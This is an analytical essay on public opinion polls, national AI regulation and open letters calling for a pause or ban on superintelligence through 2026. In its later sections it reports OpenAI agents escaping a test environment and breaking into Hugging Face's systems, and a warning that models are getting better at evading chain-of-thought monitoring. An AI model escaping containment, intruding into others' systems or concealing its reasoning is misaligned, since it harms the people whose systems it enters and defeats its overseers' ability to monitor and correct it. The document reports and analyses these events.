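In 2025 and 2026 polls, support for stopping AI development varied by tens of percentage points depending on the answer options. Support for faster development stayed low however pollsters asked about it. In one Fox News poll, 6% said AI was moving too slowly, as did 8% in an AP-NORC poll, and only two in ten voters supported going faster even when it was presented as a chance to beat China. Speeding up AI would therefore be an unpopular policy, but a politician proposing a ban could not count on support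 from most people who say they want AI to slow down.

Neither could count on voters caring very much. In Jain's poll, just 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Some may doubt that voting can change anything, or expect extinction long after their own lifetimes. Others may have said "likely" without much thought. Of the 6% who did name AI, only about a third thought extinction likely, so most of them probably had other concerns about AI.

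Jain's poll predates the September warnings, so AI may matter more to voters now. Before the midterms, Mousicos suggested that fear of AI could help decide who controlled Congress. For that to happen, people would have had to base their votes on that fear. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58% objected to superintelligence when asked, but this doesn't show that the issue would affect their votes.

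## Public opinion and regulation in other countries

In several important countries, the strictness of AI rules doesn't match how worried the public is. People in China are among the most hopeful about AI in international surveys, yet China adopted binding AI rules before almost any other country. Britons are more worried than most, but Britain still had no general AI law at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because the large international surveys cover AI in general, not superintelligence, and some of them miss much of the population in poorer countries.

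### Three international surveys

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the most carefully sampled of these surveys. Between January and April 2025, the Pew Research Center interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States, mostly by phone in richer countries and face to face in poorer ones. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across 25 countries, including the United States, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% were equally both.

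In March and April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they agreed with statements such as that AI products made them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly digest, presents the results with extra Ipsos data on China. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries online for *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), asking how AI's benefits compared with its risks and whether existing rules were adequate.

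| Country | Mainly concerned, mainly excited (Pew) | Benefits outweigh risks (Melbourne and KPMG) | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) | Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) | Existing rules adequate (Melbourne and KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | 69% | – | – | 69% |
| India | 19%, 16% | 55% | 89% | 65% | 73% |
| South Korea | 16%, 22% | 49% | 55% | 46% | 37% |
| Japan | 28%, 16% | 41% | 41% | 32% | 23% |
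| Germany | 29%, 17% | 37% | 70% | 49% | 33% |
| Britain | 39%, 13% | 37% | 57% | 39% | 33% |
| France | 35%, 15% | 33% | 47% | 42% | 32% |

The two trust columns differ by up to 24 points for the same country. Pew counted people who had "some" trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, while Ipsos asked whether people trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, which seems a stricter standard. But both pollsters found the most trust in India, then Germany, and the least in Japan, so the order of countries is more reliable than any single percentage.

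### Who is missing from online samples

India shows how much survey results can depend on the method. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, only 46% of Indian adults said they had heard or read at least a little about AI. In the online Melbourne and KPMG survey, more than 80% of Indian employees said they used AI regularly at work. Employees differ from the population as a whole, but these respondents were very unlikely to be typical even of Indian workers. If the 55% who saw more benefits than risks represent only the Indians who have heard of AI, they make up about a quarter of all Indian adults.

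Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies can overrepresent young, urban and educated people. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained when they controlled for age and education, so a surplus of graduates in the sample probably doesn't fully explain China's optimism. But these controls can't show what people who never go online think. The problem is worst for China, because Pew didn't survey it and there is no face-to-face survey to check the Chinese figures from Melbourne and KPMG against.

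Pew's Indian results have a different weakness. Only 46% of Indians said they had heard of AI, but 89% trusted their country to regulate it, so at least 43% trusted India to regulate something they hadn't reported hearing about. They were presumably expressing confidence in India or its government rather than judging its AI policy.

### Hope and worry rising together

The surveys also show trends that seem to conflict but can both be true. According to Stanford HAI, the share of Germans who told Ipsos that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that the share of Germans concerned about AI's risks rose from 65% to 79% between 2022 and 2024. People who find a chatbot useful may also realize how easily it could replace them.

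Many people in the most optimistic countries are also worried about AI. Chinese respondents were the least concerned of the 47 nationalities in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, but 67% reported at least moderate concern. In India, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points in one year, the largest increase Ipsos found in any country, while the share who said they were excited rose by 2 points.

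### British polls on superintelligence

In the Center for Data Innovation's *2024 State of AI UK*, just 21% of UK adults thought that trying to create a superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 40% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to. Yet a ban on new AI research was the only policy in the survey that more people called bad than good.

A year later, 60% of the 2,344 adults in a YouGov poll favoured a narrower ban, on developing "smarter-than-human" AI, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that the same poll found the public wanted far stricter rules than the government did. This result is compatible with the earlier one, since a person can welcome research into cancer-detecting software and still oppose building AI that is smarter than any human.

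As in the United States, milder restrictions were more popular. *2025 Poll Results* (2025), from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such rules, also used YouGov polling and found 73% support for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence and 71% support for licensing. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* gives better evidence that Britons would accept trade-offs. It reports an April 2026 survey in which a majority wanted close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development and innovation.

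The British seem to have become more worried about AI since then. Ipsos's *The British reserve* reported that AI products made 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries surveyed, and excited only 29%. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further rise in concern. Attitudes differ by age, however. In June, the Office for National Statistics found that 47% of people aged 16 to 29 expected AI to benefit them, compared with 16% of those aged 70 and over.

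The main European surveys address superintelligence less directly. In 2025 YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether effective regulation of AI or encouraging its development mattered more, and between 55% and 73% in each country chose regulation, according to its *European Political Monthly*. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* interprets European opinion as a demand for rules rather than bans. That is plausible for the AI people already use, but Europeans might still support banning superintelligence, as most Britons apparently would.

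### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Although the Chinese public is optimistic about AI, Chinese scientists and officials take the risk of losing control of it seriously. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, several leading Chinese researchers, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which would rule out fully automated recursive self-improvement.

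Six months later, a Chinese national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists the possibility that AI will seek power and try to take control from humans. The framework is non-binding guidance. It shows that some Chinese officials are concerned about superintelligence, but not that this concern has restrained any Chinese company.

### Testing the link between worry and rules

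The table below shows Pew's measure of worry in each place alongside the law there at the end of 2025. The European figure is the median for the nine EU countries Pew surveyed.

| Place | Mainly concerned | General AI law at the end of 2025 | Fits the expectation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 49% | None | No |
| Britain | 39% | None | No |
| European Union | 35% | AI Act, with large fines | Unclear |
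| Japan | 28% | Law to promote AI, without penalties | Yes |
| India | 19% | None, only voluntary guidelines | Yes |
| South Korea | 16% | Binding law, in force from January 2026 | No |
| China | No Pew figure, but hopeful in online surveys | No single law, but binding rules on algorithms and generative AI | No |

Only Japan and India clearly fit this pattern. South Korea's public was the least worried in Pew's survey, yet the country has an AI law, though a much lighter one than the EU's, while Australia has none. The EU fits no better. It has one of the world's strictest AI laws, but worry in the median EU country, at 35%, was almost the same as in the median country worldwide. The same Act applies in Italy, where half of people were mainly concerned, and in Germany, where 29% were.

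Public demand for AI regulation varies too little between countries to explain why only some governments have passed rules. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that between 57% and 86% of people thought regulation was necessary in every country surveyed except India, where 48% did. India may not be a real exception, because in a later Ipsos survey for Google, cited by Stanford HAI, it was one of the few countries where more people prioritized protecting industries through regulation than advancing science and other fields through AI.

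### China's early rules

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, its rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023, and its interim measures on generative AI in August 2023. The generative AI measures require companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public to keep its answers in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, they must also register its algorithm and submit to a security assessment. The measures exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

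China's rules tightly restrict what a chatbot may tell people but place few limits on how capable it may become. A Chinese company could in principle train a far more powerful system for internal use without breaking the 2023 measures. The rules can be explained as an extension of the government's existing control over newspapers, broadcasting and the internet, without appealing to public demand or fear of superintelligence.

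Regulation might also affect opinion by making people more hopeful about AI. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 49% of Chinese respondents knew of laws or policies on AI in their country, the highest share of any country surveyed, and 69% thought existing safeguards adequate. Across all respondents, people who thought the rules adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67). But in India, which had no AI law, even more respondents (73%) thought the safeguards adequate. Confidence in the government could make people both satisfied with its rules and more trusting of AI, whatever the rules contain.

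State control of information also makes the Chinese results harder to interpret. Censorship may keep alarming news about domestic AI from the public, and some people may hesitate to criticise a national priority in an online questionnaire. Neither effect would be easy to measure. But they can't fully explain Chinese optimism, since Nigerians were more optimistic in the same survey, with 74% seeing more benefits than risks.

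### European opinion and the AI Act

The timing of the AI Act suggests that public worry was not its original cause. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared and before concern rose in Germany between 2022 and 2024. Public opinion may have influenced the rules on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added during the negotiations, when concern was growing. Alternatively, lawmakers and voters may both have been reacting to ChatGPT.

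The EU AI Act doesn't forbid building superintelligence, but its rules for general-purpose AI models are the most relevant to it. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control under the accompanying code of practice. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

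Public support may matter more for keeping the Act than it did for creating it. YouGov notes that European leaders at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 wanted less regulation and more investment, the opposite of what majorities in all seven countries preferred. The Act's enforcement powers still took effect on schedule. Public opinion is one possible reason, but repealing a law negotiated by 27 countries is slow and difficult whatever voters think.

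Few Europeans seem to have noticed the Act at first. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, which ended in January 2025, before most of the Act's obligations applied, about a third of Germans and French people thought existing safeguards were adequate. In most advanced economies, fewer than 17% of people knew of any AI law or policy in their country. Confidence in the EU as a regulator is higher but varies by country. Poushter and colleagues found that 71% of Germans and 38% of Greeks trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Across all 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, compared with 37% who trusted the United States and 27% who trusted China.

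### Law, industry and leading AI companies

Legal tradition explains AI regulation in the EU and China better than public worry does. The EU has long required companies to show that products such as toys and medical devices are safe before selling them, and the AI Act applies much the same approach to software. China extended its internet controls to AI. Britain preferred to let existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. However, almost any law seems to fit a country's legal tradition once it has passed, and no one in 2020 could have used this explanation to predict that South Korea would pass a general AI law before Australia.

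Another common explanation is that a government loses less by regulating AI when the leading companies are based elsewhere. Most of the companies that the EU's rules on general-purpose models affect are American or Chinese, and *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*, in The Brussels Times, describes an EU survey in which 82% wanted to depend less on technology from outside the EU. But the explanation doesn't fit China, which has several of the world's leading AI companies and regulated them early, or Australia, which has none and didn't. *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations* (Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz, 2025) also reports that European voters tend to consider the EU as competitive as American companies in AI, which would make regulation seem to have little downside.

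Industrial policy best explains Britain's approach to regulating AI. The government wants AI to drive economic growth, and a strict law could deter investors. In Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, the institute's Jakob Mökander argues that Britain has little chance of competing with the United States and China in developing AI and should aim to lead in adopting it, which he says requires broad public trust. By that reasoning, public worry about AI is an economic problem even if it never affects how people vote. Ministers could respond with a safety law or with a campaign to advertise AI's benefits. A guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI urges them to go further and treat the development of superintelligence as an unprecedented security threat.

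## Open statements calling for a pause, a ban or a slower pace

Unlike poll respondents, who choose anonymously from a pollster's options, people who sign an open statement publicly endorse wording someone else wrote. Campaigners and AI workers published five prominent statements about advanced AI between March 2023 and November 2026. Leaders of the top AI companies signed the two that required little of them and mostly did not sign the other three. There is no good evidence that any of the five slowed AI development.

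### The five texts

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The letter ends with the hope of a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits of existing systems.

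Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority worldwide, alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and keep control.

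Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first.

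| Statement | Request | Addressed to | Condition or time limit | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, then governments | At least six months | 31,810, few of them from leading AI companies |
| May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Nobody in particular | None | More than 350 at launch, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
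| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence | Nobody in particular | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | 134,015, almost no leaders of AI companies |
| July 2026 | Help develop tools for slowing down | US government | None | 1,386 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's head |
| November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | The public | None | More than 1,000, including academics, campaigners and some technology executives |

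Signature totals are weak evidence of how widespread a view is, because organisers recruit signatories and people who disagree have nothing to sign. Early totals can also be wrong. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had maliciously added false names to the March letter, and said it had since improved its checks.

### How the wording affected who signed

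Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised the March 2023 letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In May he signed a one-sentence statement that, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, had no technical detail. Imprecision can't have been his only objection to the letter, because a pause would have stopped OpenAI from training a better model, while the statement didn't commit the company to anything.

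CAIS deliberately left policy out of its one-sentence statement. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message, and that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the risks and how to prevent them. Someone who considers preventing extinction a global priority might want a ban, more safety research, or a careful company to build superintelligence before a careless one does. Amodei signed the CAIS statement, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the lawyer Laurence Tribe, who in November 2026 both signed the statement against Amodei's company.

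Very few people from the industry signed the statement demanding a prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) identifies six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signatories, none of them in the corporate leadership. It identifies nobody from Meta or xAI. Of the eight companies covered, only the Chinese developer z.AI had a chief executive who signed.

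Nine months later, 1,386 employees signed the July statement, which requested tools for slowing down AI development. The increase may partly reflect rapid progress in the meantime, and the July statement was meant specifically for people in the industry. But it was also much easier to sign, since employees could support it without wanting their own companies to stop anything.

Outside the industry, people who rarely agree supported the call for a prohibition. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) names supporters including the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

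The signatories disagreed about whether superintelligence is desirable. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Bengio on what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Both could sign because the statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but takes no position on whether meeting them would be desirable. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

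### Hope and fear among AI workers

Many of the comments that signatories added to *Pacing the Frontier* combine great hopes with serious fears. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wrote that "the benefits will be enormous, from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos". He also expected an "intelligence explosion" and argued that people could manage its risks only if they built the tools for pacing AI before they needed them. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, with "immense benefit and immense risk".

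Yager's comment comes close to ambivalence, because he rates both the good and bad sides of AI as very large. These comments are a poor sample of AI workers' feelings, because only about a hundred signatories wrote one and they knew that employers and journalists would read it.

The signatories also differed on how urgent a slowdown was. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described a "deadly race" and wrote that to survive, people must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously that the statement would help establish the "possible need" for coordination. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supported unprecedented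 measures but warned that carrying them out badly could make things worse.

### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the November 2026 statement, although its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), obscured this by announcing that CAIS had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, *AISN #86*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter, described the statement as led by CAIS (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to CAIS.

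Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that AI safety researchers, ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists had signed. The signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement; Nate Soares, who wants a ban on superintelligence; Émile Torres, a critic of the whole pursuit of AGI; and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take AI Impacts' survey because he found its questions alarmist.

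Again, the wording made this possible. The text's only claim about the dangers of self-improving AI is that Anthropic warns of them, so someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary could still sign because they consider Anthropic hypocritical or dislike its growing power. The text also proposes no law. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, went further and urged Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to push for legislation that would make its competitors stop too. An accelerationist would presumably refuse to sign a statement that made those demands.

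Some signatories had other reasons to oppose Anthropic. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open AI models. In July, Amodei had called for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop such models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Igor Babuschkin runs a new AI company. The accusations could still be true, but these interests are a reason not to assume that every signatory acted out of fear of superintelligence.

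Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after a researcher resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted a spokesperson who said that the company had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". Openness does not answer the November signatories' main complaint, which was that Anthropic describes the danger and races ahead anyway.

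### An event study at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested whether hearing the arguments changes people's minds, and used the CAIS sentence as one of its survey questions. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees could answer the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed it both times.

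In one question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer.

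Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 chose a higher range and 6 a lower one. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if moves in either direction had been equally likely, 29 or more of the 35 would have chosen a higher range only about once in 17,000 times.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher probability | Gave a lower probability | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
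| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event apparently persuaded newcomers most, which would make sense if the others had already heard the arguments. The fall among experts comes from just two people and could easily be due to chance.

Agreement with the CAIS sentence rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of about two people, because almost everyone already agreed with it. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. Before the talk, 43% of respondents had put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% agreed with the sentence while thinking a catastrophe less likely than not. This supports Hendrycks's reasoning that people with very different estimates of the danger can accept the same sentence.

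The study has serious limits. People who go to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical, and half of those present did not complete both surveys. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the CAIS sentence, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some attendees may have given higher answers after the talk because they sensed what the speaker wanted. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and no later survey to show whether the change lasted. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in finding that the event worked. The results are reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change what newcomers say immediately afterwards, but not that it makes them support a pause, because nobody asked them about one.

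### Objections and the organisers' replies

Critics found the March 2023 letter vague, partly because it didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute replied that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above a set amount. That approach is workable, but the prohibition proposed in 2025 is less clearly defined. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement uses "most", which would also ban less capable systems. Nor does the text explain who would decide that scientists had reached the consensus required to lift the ban. Because AI researchers' estimates of the danger vary so widely, that requirement could keep a ban in place for decades.

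Critics were already objecting in 2023 that warnings about AI served as marketing. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power suits Altman's marketing strategy. The writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque. He suspected AI executives of copying social media companies, which had gained a say in writing the rules by asking for regulation.

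Hendrycks described the May 2023 statement as a "coming-out" for leaders who had expressed such fears only in private. If so, their fears deserve more trust than public statements alone would, but outsiders have to take his word for it. Hinton is a stronger example because he left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The objection that such statements are marketing is much more convincing against the May 2023 and July 2026 statements, which many people who sell AI signed, than against the call for a prohibition, which would have stopped the companies from pursuing their main ambition.

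The hardest objection to answer is that nobody could enforce a pause. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute replied that a pause would affect only the few developers of the largest models, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also pointed out that biologists in the 1970s halted some experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules. Those biologists, however, were not competing to launch products worth billions of dollars. The institute conceded that putting the necessary governance in place would take longer than six months. A pause long enough to finish that work might also be long enough for other countries to catch up.

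The July 2026 signatories largely accepted this objection. They wrote that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. Some experts Nolan consulted suggested an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side can verify that the other is complying. Asking for the tools first is sensible, but governments may still decide not to use them.

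### What followed each statement

O'Brien reports that none of the major AI companies heeded the March 2023 letter, and Elon Musk, its most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. The Future of Life Institute claimed some influence on governments, writing that UNESCO had used the letter to urge member states to adopt UNESCO's AI ethics principles faster. The timing and UNESCO's stated reason are consistent with that claim. But adopting the principles did not amount to a pause, and ChatGPT's sudden popularity had already given governments a reason to act.

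The CAIS sentence had its clearest effect on surveys. Pollsters put it to American voters within two months, Harvard students did the same in 2024, and Kestin and Soares did in 2026, all using the original wording. Its effect on policy is much less certain. Altman had asked the Senate for regulation earlier in May 2023, and the heads of all three companies had already discussed the subject with President Biden, so the sentence can't have caused either.

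The call for a prohibition did not lead to one. When it appeared, the White House was trying to reduce limits on AI development, and by the following July AI companies' employees thought automated AI research could be close. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, had the more modest aim of stigmatising the race until the US government stepped in. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published calls for regulation in the summer of 2026. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that Washington intervened twice in the same weeks to restrict or delay new models. Companies facing unpredictable orders have a commercial reason to want settled rules, whether or not they worry about stigma.

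*Pacing the Frontier* was published shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Altman did not sign, but in an interview published the same day he said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. In September, the heads of leading companies called for a slowdown. The order of events suggests that the employees had some influence on the executives, but the break-in may have alarmed both groups. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes a surge of public attention after the Anthropic researcher's resignation on September 9. Amodei had signed the July statement, so his later appeal probably reflected views he already held.

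Even Anthropic was slow to turn the idea into a policy. In October, someone leaked a draft AI safety bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that his team was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation.

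The day after the statement against Anthropic, the company's stock market listing raised more than $81 billion, a record. This is weak evidence about the statement's influence, because most investors had probably decided by then. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted only about 430 signatures on the evening of the listing, and the total passed 1,000 within the week. A damaged reputation for safety would be more likely to hurt Anthropic when it recruits researchers or lobbies legislators, but it is too early to measure either effect.

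## Employees who build the systems they fear

Most AI workers who publicly call for a slowdown go back to building more powerful models, as Thompson (2026) observed in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. Many have a reasoned case for building what they fear, though some may be hypocrites. The case rests on claims about rivals, safety research and the value of having a careful company in the lead. The events of 2026 tested several of those claims and led at least one researcher to resign.

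### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for handling catastrophic risks. If a model became dangerously capable, for example at helping people make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards before going further. Anthropic wrote that the plan "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready, as quoted in PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

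Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that it was high. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. No company could meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the further argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

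The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Outside reviewers examine the report in some circumstances.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had anticipated the criticism by saying that it had always planned to revise the policy. That is true, but a promise to stop is most useful when stopping requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected the sacrifice to grow. The change is weaker evidence that Anthropic had stopped caring about safety, because it could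 have kept the promise and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would never have to pause, an option it says it rejected.

### From the June warning to the September essay

In both its February decision and its June warning about recursive self-improvement, Anthropic refused to stop alone. Any pause would need the other leading laboratories to join and to prove they were observing it. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the company loosely modelled this arrangement on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think the company's call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown.

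OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face may have made researchers more conscious of fears they already had, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). OpenAI paused some development while it investigated, but by August 28 it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) on September 6, three days after the company released its most capable public model. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because, given what its rivals were doing, he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that this didn't make a great acceleration the right choice for researchers collectively.

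Pachocki's main technical worry was monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The company doesn't reward or punish that text during training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety requirements, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

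### Coxon's resignation

Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post in which he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

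Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies shouldn't decide by themselves to develop such systems, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not accuse anyone of faking safety work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. His account is useful evidence of what his colleagues believed, but it does not show misconduct at Anthropic.

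Several colleagues confirmed Coxon's account within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called the account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

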